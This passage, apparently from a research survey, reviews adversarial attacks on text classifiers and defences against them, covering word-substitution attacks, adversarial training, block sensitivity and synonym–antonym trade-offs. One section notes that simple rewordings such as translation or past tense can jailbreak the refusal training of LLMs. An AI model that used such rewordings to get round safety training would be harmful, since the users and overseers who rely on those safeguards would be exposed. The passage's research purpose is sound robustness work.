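Less varied training data does not always make a model less robust. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained a Llama 2 classifier on inference examples written by another Llama 2 model. They took these examples to be less diverse than MNLI and expected the classifier to do worse on HANS, but found no consistent decline, although further training on original MNLI examples usually gave better results. When every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, the label was "entailment" 90% of the time in MNLI and 92% of the time in the synthetic data, so the misleading clue was hardly stronger.

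Zhang and Pavlick then selected synthetic examples in which this kind of overlap always meant entailment. Accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where this overlap suggests the wrong label. A clue that reliably predicts the label in training can therefore do far more damage than a general lack of variety.

Texts can also become harder for a model with little change in wording. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared IMDB reviews with versions that people had minimally edited to reverse the verdict. (These are not adversarial examples as defined here, because the correct label changes.) Word counts in the two versions correlated at 0.99 and readability scores at 0.95, but a measure of how much each text helps a model predict its label correlated at only 0.09. The edits changed which reviews were hard but did not significantly change their average difficulty.

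Bai and colleagues found significant changes on every measure of difficulty and diversity they applied to a second dataset, in which a language model had rewritten paragraphs to contradict its earlier answers. But their diversity measures were mostly counts of words, syllables and sentences, which reflect length more than variety. They could not compare disagreement between annotators because each text had only one label.

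### Adding reworded texts to the training data

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested adversarial training on IMDB, MR (also called Rotten Tomatoes), Yelp reviews and SNLI. They attacked training texts with their own method, A2T, and in each pass added adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. A2T takes its synonyms from the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler but filters them more strictly.

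The table shows what share of BERT's lost accuracy this recovered. The shares are calculated from attack success rates, since clean accuracy changed by about half a point or less.

| Dataset | Training texts | A2T (%) | TextFooler (%) | BAE (%) | PWWS (%) | PSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20,000 | 70 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 62 |
| MR | 8,500 | 37 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Yelp | 30,000 | 55 | −4 | 9 | 4 | 34 |
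| SNLI | 550,000 | 71 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The defence worked much better against the attack used in training than against most others. The difference was clearest on SNLI, where the defence recovered 71% against A2T and at most 5% against the other four attacks. SNLI has far more training texts than the other datasets, but this did not help it resist unfamiliar substitutions. It was also the most vulnerable dataset under every attack, with an ASR of 97.5% under TextFooler, so the relatively low vulnerability of SciTail and QNLI does not extend to all inference datasets.

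IMDB and MR both consist of film reviews, yet the defence recovered much more on IMDB against every attack. IMDB has more than twice as many training texts, and they are much longer, so they may cover more ways to praise or condemn a film. But longer reviews also give the model more clues, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In the most direct test of whether ordinary variety helps, Yoo and Qi also added about the same number of reworded texts that did not come from an attack. They produced these either by translating texts into German and back or with SSMBA, which corrupts parts of a text and has a language model fill them in. Against A2T, back-translation recovered 23% of the accuracy BERT had lost on IMDB and 5 to 9% on the other datasets. SSMBA recovered 31% on IMDB, 8% on Yelp, 4% on SNLI and nothing on MR. With RoBERTa, SSMBA raised the ASR on MR from 18.6% to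 21.8%. Ordinary rewording therefore helps somewhat, but much less than examples from the attack itself.

Adding more examples from one attack does not make up for the lack of other kinds. On IMDB, adding adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set made BERT more robust than adding larger shares. Similarly, in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), the performance of a model that answers questions about a passage collapsed when 30% or more of its training examples came from a single attack, apparently because the model had learned that attack's peculiarities.

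### Edits that change the label

All these rewordings are supposed to keep the label, which limits how much they can differ from the original. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) drops this restriction. Some of its edits reverse the label, as when "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza". Others mix texts and their labels, so a text that takes half its words from an article on surfing and half from one on machine learning gets half of each label. An adaptive version mixes texts from the classes that the model confuses most often.

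Harel-Canada and colleagues trained BERT on six datasets with only ten original examples per label, which they expanded thirtyfold with such edits. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They report that augmentation improved robustness in 12 configurations, 11 of which involved label-changing edits. The contrast is smaller in the individual results, where the best label-changing method lowered the ASR in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and the best label-preserving method lowered it in 9.

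The difference between tasks was larger. On the three topic datasets (AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo! Answers), the best label-changing method lowered the ASR under all three attacks, by 11 points on average. On the three sentiment datasets (Amazon, Yelp and IMDB), it raised the ASR by 3 points on average. The sentiment results ranged from a 30-point fall on IMDB under TextFooler to a 25-point rise on Yelp under TextBugger. Augmentation made the sentiment classifiers about 5% more accurate on ordinary texts, but accuracy and robustness were negatively correlated (−0.28).

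One would expect this if identifying a topic depends on recognisable terms, while identifying an opinion depends on wordings that the extra texts still don't cover. But the sentiment classifiers were already poor without augmentation, scoring 65 to 75% on datasets where guessing scores 50%. A weak classifier can have a low ASR because its answers depend little on the text, so training it better may raise its ASR. Each success rate was also measured on at most 100 attacked texts, so differences of ten points could be chance.

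Mixing texts adds variety, but it also trains the model to be less certain, because a mixed text gets a mixed label, such as half surfing and half machine learning. Label smoothing has much the same effect, and it improved robustness in Wang and Lin's benchmark without adding any new wording. Some of the gain on topics may therefore come from the mixed labels.

### Imitating human attackers

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, compared two datasets that they say differ in variety. Adversarial NLI contains longer, more varied inference examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool successive models. The other dataset contains short, less varied messages for hate speech detection, also written to fool models. The researchers trained a language model to imitate one round of human attacks, added its output to a classifier's training data, and tested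 the classifier on later rounds.

On Adversarial NLI, a classifier trained only on the first round of human attacks scored 32.5% on the second round and 29.4% on the third, no better than guessing among three labels. The best imitation method for each round raised accuracy to 43.4% and 40.2%. The hate speech classifier was scored on the probability that it ranks a random hateful message above a random harmless one. The better method raised this score from 0.78 to 0.80 on one later round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on another, which is within the margin of error. Adversarial NLI, the more varied dataset, gained more, but the tasks also differed and its classifier had more room to improve.

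Adding TextFooler's versions of the first-round examples instead lowered accuracy on the second round to 27.9% and left it almost unchanged on the third. Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain this. Only 51 of the 100 TextFooler examples that the researchers checked still had the correct label, but one of the imitation methods improved robustness with only 39 correct labels out of 100.

General similarity to future attacks did not predict which examples would help either. TextFooler's examples resembled the second round of human attacks more closely than the less accurate imitation method's examples did, but they were less useful. The more accurate imitation method, which produced more correct labels, mostly recombined phrases from earlier attacks. For example, it applied a statement about the population of Nassau County to Crystal Mountain, a ski resort from another example. It added little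 new vocabulary but repeated the attackers' strategies in new contexts. Together with the A2T results, this suggests that variety helps the defender when it covers the kinds of change an attacker makes, which a count of different words does not measure.

### Larger models and uncovered wordings

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) applies the coverage argument to large language models that should refuse harmful requests. It argues that small training sets cannot cover the diversity of natural language, which leaves models vulnerable to changes as simple as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. It proposes using a second model to generate a wider range of training prompts. Refusing requests is a different task from classifying texts, but the attacker has the same advantage because a request can be worded in far more ways than any training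 set can contain.

More varied training data can also weaken such defences. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama 3.1 models on ordinary answers from either one language model or several, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Using a single source carried the greater risk of detailed, harmful responses when small models had written the answers, but using several sources carried the greater risk when large models had written them. The researchers suggest that large models may differ in their safety behaviour, so that mixing their answers provides conflicting training examples. They caution that the sources also differed in style and safety training, so the reversal cannot be attributed to diversity of wording alone.

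## Are tasks that depend on finer meaning harder to defend?

According to the semantic task complexity hypothesis, inference tasks are harder to defend than sentiment tasks because a single word more often decides the answer. Counting a dataset's wordings does not show how much each word matters to the label, so testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how sensitive the correct label is to small changes in the text. Mathematicians have long had such a measure for yes/no functions.

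### Sensitivity in five bits

Take a function that reads five bits, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity at a string $x$ is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time:

$$s(f,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string with bit $i$ flipped, and each term is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

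The parity function returns yes if the number of 1s is even. Flipping any bit changes the output, so its sensitivity is 5 at all 32 strings. The majority function returns yes if at least three bits are 1. At 11100, flipping any of the three 1s changes the output but flipping a 0 does not, so the sensitivity is 3. The same holds for all 20 strings that split three to two. In the other 12, at least four bits agree, so no single flip changes the output and the sensitivity is 0. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore $20 \times 3 / 32 = 1.875$.

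Block sensitivity also allows flips of several bits at once. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one group changes the answer. For the input 11110, no single flip changes the majority, but flipping two of the 1s does. The four 1s form two non-overlapping pairs, so the block sensitivity is 2. Similarly, in language, replacing a whole phrase can reverse the answer when replacing any one of its words would not.

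### From bits to sentences

Words have no single opposite to flip to, and most random replacements produce nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore consider only replacements that are plausible in context. Let $f$ give each text a score from −1 (certainly negative) to +1 (certainly positive). The sensitivity of a part $P$ of the text $x$ is the variance of the score over natural texts $X$ that match $x$ everywhere outside $P$:

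$$s(f,x,P) = \mathrm{Var}\left(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\right).$$

Block sensitivity is the highest total that any division of the text into separate parts can reach:

$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1, \dots, P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} s(f,x,P_i).$$

Each part contributes at most 1, which happens when half of its plausible replacements make the text clearly positive and half make it clearly negative.

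In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", plausible substitutes for "seductive" include "brilliant", "charming" and "stylish". All of them leave the review positive, so the word's sensitivity is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", plausible substitutes for "funny" include "honest" and "bleak". The scores vary widely, so its sensitivity is 0.58.

To estimate these quantities, Hahn and colleagues used XLNet, a 2019 language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. XLNet wrote ten replacements for each part, and a RoBERTa model trained on the task scored the results. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible parts, so they examined only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger chunks. This makes the estimates somewhat too low. On 20 short film-review sentences where they could check every part, the shortcut lowered the average from 1.59 to 1.35 but kept the sentences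 in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.95).

One highly sensitive text comes from RTE, the inference dataset based on news and Wikipedia. In the premise, Steve Jobs "was attacked by Sculley and other Apple executives" and resigned a few weeks later. This entails the hypothesis, "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". The models found five separate places where a plausible edit removes the entailment. In the premise, "Chris Cook" can replace "Steve Jobs", or the word "Apple" can be deleted. In the hypothesis, "Google" can replace "Apple", "later" can be added before "worked", or "returned to" can replace "worked for". Jobs did return to Apple, but that does not follow from the premise.

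### A survey of 15 tasks

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks, usually on at least 150 texts each. Simple text classification tasks, such as judging customer reviews, scored low, with most texts below three. SST-2 was about as low. So were QQP and STS-B, a dataset in which models rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The other GLUE tasks scored substantially higher, and the highest averages belonged to RTE, MRPC and WSC. (WSC asks what a pronoun refers to when only an understanding of the situation can settle it.)

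QQP and MRPC are both paraphrase datasets, but their block sensitivity differs widely, so the measure reflects a dataset's quirks as well as the type of task. For example, Hahn and colleagues expect accidental clues to lower block sensitivity. If one sentence of an inference pair reveals the label, editing the other within the range of typical examples is less likely to change the label.

Sensitivity predicted which tasks were difficult for simple models. A bag-of-embeddings model averages the vectors of all the words in a text and computes its answer from that average. Suppose that no word vector is longer than $C$, and that the answer changes by at most $L$ times the change in the average. Replacing a share $p$ of the words then moves the average by at most $2Cp$ and the answer by at most $2LCp$, so the variance is at most $2L^2C^2p^2$. The shares of all the parts add up to 1, so their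 squares add up to at most 1, and

$$bs(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2,$$

no matter how long the text is. Such a model cannot represent a task whose sensitivity exceeds this limit.

Hahn and colleagues measured performance as the share of errors a model avoids compared with always giving the most common label. Across tasks, the correlation between this share and block sensitivity was −0.71 for the bag-of-embeddings model and −0.82 for a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text in both directions, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa. Pretraining on large amounts of text apparently lets a model learn sensitive tasks about as well as insensitive ones. Within SST-2, RoBERTa still made more errors on the more sensitive sentences, which tended to mix praise and criticism.

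These estimates depend on RoBERTa's labels, so a high score could reflect a brittle model instead of a sensitive task. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the altered versions of 60 texts from SST-2 and 30 from RTE. Estimates based on human labels correlated closely with the automatic ones (0.85 and 0.91), and RTE remained far more sensitive than SST-2. The human-based estimates for RTE were somewhat lower, so a little of its measured sensitivity may come from RoBERTa's brittleness. In a second experiment, people looked for separate places in a text where an edit would change the label. They found more in RTE, although they could edit only the premise.

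### Why a sensitive task might be harder to defend

Block sensitivity counts edits that change the correct label, whereas an attacker looks for edits that change the model's answer but not the correct label, as Hahn and colleagues point out. Any link between block sensitivity and vulnerability to attack must therefore depend on what the model learns. On a sensitive task, the model must react to small changes in many places and ignore equally small changes elsewhere.

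Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) formalise this difficulty in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Most defences make a model ignore changes up to a certain size, so they need a measure of distance between inputs. That measure is aligned with the task if every input with the same correct label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Otherwise, no single limit on the size of changes works.

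A defence that makes a model ignore small edits should miss more meaningful changes when a task has more places where a small edit changes the correct label. For example, suppose a premise mentions a baby and the hypothesis is "A nurse is feeding a child". Replacing "child" with "boy" changes the correct label, but replacing it with "youngster" does not. If the first edit moves the sentence by 0.2 and the second by 0.3 (invented distances), a defence that makes the model ignore changes up to 0.25 will make it miss "boy" and still leave it exposed to "youngster". In a film review, neither word affects the verdict, so the defender can safely raise the limit to 0.3.

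Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. One defended model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. They then made changes within that size that led human judges to see a different digit. The model agreed with the judges on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. They also proved that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. The proof applies to any kind of input, but the experiment does not show how severe the conflict is for text.

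Defences that add random noise face another difficulty, which the five-bit functions illustrate. If each bit flips with a probability of 0.2 before it reaches the model, the best possible guess is right 73% of the time for majority but only 54% for parity, because a single flip reverses parity. Consistent with this, RSMI, which adds noise and masks words, recovered a much smaller share of the lost accuracy on QNLI than on AG News or IMDB.

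Training on noisy inputs can also teach a model the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind BERT and its successors, on yes/no functions with noisy bits. Transformers learned several standard functions despite the noise. But the function that best predicts the label from noisy input is often less sensitive to input changes than the true one, and in those cases transformers typically failed to learn the true function. Their general tendency to learn insensitive functions adds to the problem. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers can represent very sensitive functions, but that on long inputs, tiny changes to their parameters tend to produce much less sensitive ones.

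It is uncertain how far this theory applies to sentences. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, if inputs are long enough, a randomly initialized transformer has some input for which no single bit flip changes its answer. This implies that transformers should be unable to learn even the function that copies the first bit, but in experiments with inputs of practical length, they learned it easily.

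### Why it might not be

An attacker needs only one weak point, whereas block sensitivity measures how many there are. Suppose one model of five-bit strings copies the first bit and another takes the majority. The copying model has an average sensitivity of 1, compared with 1.875 for the majority model. Yet an attacker who may flip one bit can change the copying model's answer on all 32 strings, but the majority model's on only 20. A model that relies on a single clue can therefore have low average sensitivity and still be vulnerable on every input.

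Block sensitivity also deliberately excludes unnatural text. "A boring, witty, seductive movie" hardly affects the estimate because reviewers seldom write like that, but attack programs often produce such odd combinations. A task can therefore be simple on text people normally write while a model trained on it fails on wording they would avoid.

A model may represent edits that change the label differently from edits that preserve it. If it has learned how "child", "boy" and "youngster" differ, it can change its prediction when "boy" replaces "child" and the label changes, but keep its prediction when "youngster" replaces "child" and the label stays the same. RoBERTa's good results on sensitive tasks suggest that pretraining teaches some of these distinctions, although results on ordinary test texts do not show whether the model still makes them under attack.

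SST-2 shows most clearly that less sensitive tasks are not always less vulnerable. It is among the least sensitive tasks in the survey, yet TextFooler overturned 92% of RoBERTa's correct answers on it, and under PromptAttack GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable on SST-2 than on RTE. Sensitivity also does not predict how well defences work. MRPC and RTE are among the three most sensitive tasks, but temperature scaling recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy on MRPC than on SST-2, and the purifier LLAMOS recovered more on RTE.

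Some successful attacks on sentiment classifiers change the text's actual sentiment, so the model's new answer is not an error. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) tested six attack methods and found that they often did this on short Yelp reviews with a clear verdict. But this cannot account for most of the high attack success rate on SST-2, because people in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues mostly gave TextFooler's altered reviews their original label. The task may have low sensitivity while the models trained on it react to changes that don't affect the sentiment.

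### The model's own sensitivity to single words

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, who counted how often changing one word fools a classifier, also proposed a measure of the model's own sensitivity. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, they define $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly classified texts in which putting $w$ in place of some other word changes the model's answer. Robustness to single words is then

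$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w).$$

If the vocabulary had only two words, and one could change the answer on 30% of texts and the other on 10%, $\rho$ would be 80%. $\rho$ depends on how many words work on a text, while attack success rate depends only on whether any word does.

Computing $\rho$ exactly took 197 hours of processor time for AG News and 115 for the film-review sentences in MR. Words varied widely in their effect. On MR, almost every word could change the answer on at least 12.4% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% of words could each change it on up to 49.4%. On AG News, the corresponding figures were 6.5% and 38.7%.

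For their wider comparison, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues used a faster search that tries the most promising substitutions first. This search misses some successful substitutions, so the values in the table are slightly too high. The values are percentages for test texts, before and after the defence that trains on texts with one replaced word.

| Dataset | BERT, no defence | BERT, with defence | DistilBERT, no defence | DistilBERT, with defence |
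|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| MR | 77.2 | 83.1 | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| SST-2 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| Hate speech | 71.4 | 92.5 | 72.9 | 91.6 |

Both film-review datasets have low block sensitivity, but single words easily sway the models trained on them. The defence also helped much less on these datasets than on hate speech. All four datasets only require classifying single texts, so large differences in robustness arise even when a task doesn't involve comparing meanings.

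The table also shows that $\rho$, which depends on the number of weak points, does not predict attack success. For undefended BERT, $\rho$ was much higher on AG News than on SST-2, but the single-word attack succeeded about equally often on both. With the defence, $\rho$ was almost as high on hate speech as on AG News, but the attack succeeded almost twice as often on hate speech. If only a few words in the vocabulary can fool the classifier on a text, $\rho$ stays high but the attack still succeeds.

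Even a perfect sentiment classifier would score below 100% on this measure, because $\rho$ also counts words that should change the label. The attack is stricter than $\rho$ about preserving meaning. Human raters judged that 93% of its altered film reviews and 87% of its altered news items kept their original label, compared with 69% and 80% for TextFooler. The single-word attack's high success rate on MR therefore mostly reflects real classifier errors on a task with low sensitivity.

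Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measured a model's sensitivity differently, by adding random noise to the vector of one token at a time and recording how often the model's answer changed. RoBERTa, which they trained without the usual pretraining, changed its answer in 0.2% of cases on MRPC and 3% on QQP. An LSTM, a one-directional relative of the BiLSTM, changed its answer in 15% of cases on MRPC and 9% on QQP. MRPC is the more sensitive of the two tasks, but only the LSTM changed its answer more often on MRPC than on QQP. They also linked lower sensitivity to better robustness, but in experiments on images with common corruptions such as blur, not on text under attack.

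Measures that change one position at a time also miss attacks that combine several changes that would each be harmless alone. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) instead proposes adding noise to all positions at once. This would be closer to an attack like TextFooler, which can change several words, although random noise is still much weaker than a deliberate search.

### Synonyms and antonyms on the same datasets

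Research since 2021 has mostly examined one part of the problem at a time. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) applied Hahn and colleagues' method to prompted language models on datasets including SST-2, RTE and MNLI, but it compared prompts rather than defences. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, found that inference models with high benchmark accuracy often change their answers after small rewordings that preserve the meaning. This confirms that inference models are fragile but does not show that they are more fragile than sentiment models.

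Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, came closest to measuring both kinds of failure on the same datasets. Their synonym attack replaces any number of words with near-synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. For example, a model still labelled two questions about analog and digital systems as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

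The defence was SAFER, which in this version trains the model on sentences with randomly substituted synonyms. The table shows attack success rates on BERT in per cent. SNLI is the inference dataset based on photo captions.

| Dataset | Synonym attack, no defence | Synonym attack, SAFER | Antonym attack, no defence | Antonym attack, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 36.6 | 10.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
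| SNLI | 27.5 | 4.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| QQP | 21.2 | 4.8 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| MRPC | 8.2 | 3.2 | 67.8 | 77.2 |

On all four datasets, training on synonyms made the model more likely to miss antonyms. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues described also occurs in text. The antonym figures are probably too high, since some antonyms don't change the correct label, but this affects both the undefended and defended models.

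Vulnerability again does not track block sensitivity. MRPC is the most sensitive of the three surveyed datasets here (SNLI was not in the survey), but it was the least vulnerable to synonyms. Yet it was the most vulnerable classification dataset in Wang and Lin's benchmark. The benchmark used a different list of substitutes, which may explain part of the contradiction. MRPC's low rate under synonyms and high rate under antonyms would also fit a model that tends to predict "paraphrase", the more common label, regardless of wording.

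The defence results fit the hypothesis better. Since SAFER hardly changed clean accuracy, the fall in the synonym attack's success rate approximates the share of lost accuracy that SAFER recovered. This share was 77% on QQP, 71% on MNLI and 61% on MRPC, the order their sensitivity would predict. But three datasets can fall into the predicted order by chance, and MRPC's share is based on a drop of only five points. The attack also used the same synonyms as the training, which favours the defence on every dataset.

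Whether defending against synonym attacks makes a model more vulnerable to antonym attacks depends on the defense method. On QQP, adversarial training with A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 21.2% to 14.7% and that of antonym attacks from 44.9% to 36.3%. On MNLI, A2T left the antonym rate almost unchanged. When Chen and colleagues replaced the antonym attack with one that adds or removes a negation, SAFER made the model more vulnerable on QQP but not noticeably so on MNLI.

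Chen and colleagues then designed a defence that trains on both kinds of edit. It moves the model's representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. On MNLI, their best variant lowered the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% and that of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%. A sensitive task can therefore be defended against both, but with less protection against synonyms than SAFER alone gives, which had lowered the synonym rate to 10.6%.

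Their experiments cannot show whether this trade-off is larger on sensitive tasks, because they chose tasks in which an antonym usually changes the label and did not report results for sentiment. They also tried toxic comment detection, but they could almost always add toxic words without changing the model's answer, so there was no trade-off to study.

Undefended models can also ignore changes of meaning. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited programming problems and gave them to six frontier models of the time. When they replaced ordinary terms with specialised ones, such as "characters" with "phonemes", the models' code still passed the tests for the original problem in 56% of cases. They recommend jointly rewarding models for staying steady under harmless noise and adapting when the meaning changes.

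### Are simple tasks easier to attack and easier to repair?

Two studies suggest that simple tasks are easier to attack. In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021), an attack that can insert, delete and replace words cut accuracy on sentiment by more than 95% while editing less than 4% of the tokens. On inference, it had to edit up to 10% for a similar effect. But these percentages depend on text length. The attack edited 1.3% of the text on IMDB, which is about three words in an average review, and 10% of an average MNLI pair is also about three words.

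Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, applied the same attacks and defence to five biomedical tasks, using four BERT-type models with biomedical pretraining. They considered the simplest task to be classifying sentences from research abstracts as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. The other tasks were to identify how a disease and a treatment are related, answer research questions, judge whether one clinical sentence follows from another, and rate how similar two clinical sentences are.

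Sentence classification lost the most performance under attack but also gained the most from adversarial training. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simpler tasks may be easier both to attack and to defend. Tasks that lose more have more to regain, so the table gives each task's average loss across character-level and word-level attacks, and the share of that loss that adversarial training recovered. All values are calculated from Moradi and Samwald's results. The similarity task uses a correlation instead of accuracy, and two other tasks use F1.

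| Task | Training texts | Points lost | Recovered by training on word-level attacks (%) | Recovered by training on both kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 190,000 | 24.1 | 51 | 67 |
| Disease–treatment relation | 2,919 | 19.6 | 54 | 76 |
| Question answering | 8,000 | 19.0 | 46 | 65 |
| Sentence similarity | 675 | 18.8 | 34 | 57 |
| Inference | 11,232 | 18.4 | 42 | 64 |

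When training used only word-level attacks, the two tasks that classify a single text recovered more than the three that compare two texts, which fits the small recovered shares on SciTail and QNLI. But when training also included misspellings, the gap between sentence classification and inference shrank from nine points to three. If the gap came from a lasting difference in how finely the tasks depend on meaning, a wider range of attacks should not have reduced it so easily.

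Some of the remaining gap may come from edits that change the correct label. One of Moradi and Samwald's inference examples replaces "acute" with "severe" in a hypothesis about a heart attack. The model changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral", and they counted this as a failure. But in medicine, "acute" means sudden in onset, not severe, so the new answer was arguably right.

The similarity task recovered the least with either kind of training, which block sensitivity does not easily explain. In the survey by Hahn and colleagues, the general similarity dataset STS-B had about the same low block sensitivity as sentiment analysis. The clinical version may be more sensitive, but it also had only 675 training pairs, far fewer than any other task in the comparison.

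## Can robustness be predicted from statistics of the training data?

The small training set of the clinical similarity task suggests that, whatever the task, a dataset's robustness may depend partly on how many training texts it has, how varied their words are, and how clearly the labels differ. If so, one could estimate a classifier's vulnerability from its training texts before training or attacking it. A 2024 study did this for several older language models, and its estimates were typically off by about four percentage points. But its 500 training sets came from just nine collections of text, so they contain far less information than 500 independent sets would.

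### Predictive but fragile features

Training data could affect robustness because some patterns predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this case with image experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, but their definitions apply to any input.

They call any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

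$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the most harmful change in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

For example, suppose that every review contains either "movie" or "film" but not both, and that "movie" appears in 60% of favourable reviews and "film" in 60% of unfavourable ones (invented figures). A feature that is +1 for "movie" and −1 for "film" has an average agreement with the label of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a model can gain accuracy by using it. But an attacker who can swap the words in any review can make the feature disagree with every label, which lowers the agreement to −1. A second feature reflects the reviewer's overall verdict and matches the label in 90% of reviews. If the attacker can reverse it in only another 10%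 of reviews, its agreement falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and it remains useful.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They started with a robust model, produced by adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the robust model represented the two almost identically. The altered image kept the features that the robust model used, but its other features no longer predicted the label. A new classifier, trained on these images in the ordinary way, did well on the original test images both with and without an attack. When they built the images with an ordinary model instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

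In another experiment, they changed each image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a chosen class, and labelled the image with that class. To a person, the training set looked completely mislabelled. Yet a classifier trained on it was accurate on unaltered test images with their correct labels, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes.

In these experiments, ordinary training produced a robust or a fragile model depending on the data. Ilyas and colleagues add that vulnerability can have other causes. In the closest parallel for text, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary training on the most robust half of SST-2 raised accuracy under attack. But attackers can't make invisible changes to words, so the image results don't show how much of the predictive information in a text dataset is fragile.

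### Sample size and geometry

Robust learning may also need more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each averaging 0.15 under one label and −0.15 under the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so that each number is only weak evidence of the label. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the training examples that have one of the labels, then averages each number across all the examples. It uses these averages as weights and adds up the weighted numbers in each new input.

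After one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On new inputs the errors largely cancel out, and the classifier is right about 99% of the time. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every number in the input by 0.05 in the more harmful direction, so that the errors add up and accuracy falls to about 4%. With ten training examples, the weights are good enough for about 99% accuracy even under this attack. A training set can therefore be large enough for high clean accuracy but too small for robustness.

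This toy attack is more like making small changes to an image's pixels than replacing a few words. For text, a large training set does not guarantee robustness: SNLI has one and is still highly vulnerable.

The geometry of the classes could also matter. If a model represents texts as vectors and the classes lie far apart, an attacker should have to move a text further to change its label. This is less clear in high-dimensional spaces, where most of the volume lies near the edge. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in three dimensions but 95% in 300. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, describe the idea that many points therefore lie close to the boundary between classes, where a small change can push them across. They acknowledge that this does not rigorously establish a cause. The edge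 of a ball is also different from a boundary between two classes.

In experiments with text classifiers, adversarial examples transferred well mainly to models whose word vectors had the same number of dimensions as those of the model used to create them. The researchers then built a defence that combines models with different numbers of dimensions. Developers choose the number of dimensions, so it can't explain why the same model is more vulnerable on one dataset than on another.

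### Thirteen features of 500 training sets

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, directly tested whether statistics of the training data predict vulnerability. They used nine corpora of labelled texts. Four contain customer reviews from Amazon or Yelp, with one corpus from each site labelled positive or negative and another labelled from one to five stars. The others are AG News, DBpedia, Yahoo! Answers, Banking77 (bank customers' questions, sorted by what the customer wants) and a set of tweets sorted by emoji.

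From each corpus, Dang and colleagues set aside 100 test texts. They then repeatedly picked a corpus at random and drew 900 training texts and 100 validation texts from it, until they had 500 such samples. For each sample, they computed 13 features of the training texts:

| Aspect of the data | Features |
|---|---|
| Position of the texts as vectors | mean distance between classes, Fisher's discriminant ratio, Calinski–Harabasz index, Davies–Bouldin index, number of clusters |
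| Labels | number of classes, skewness, kurtosis (how peaked the distribution is) |
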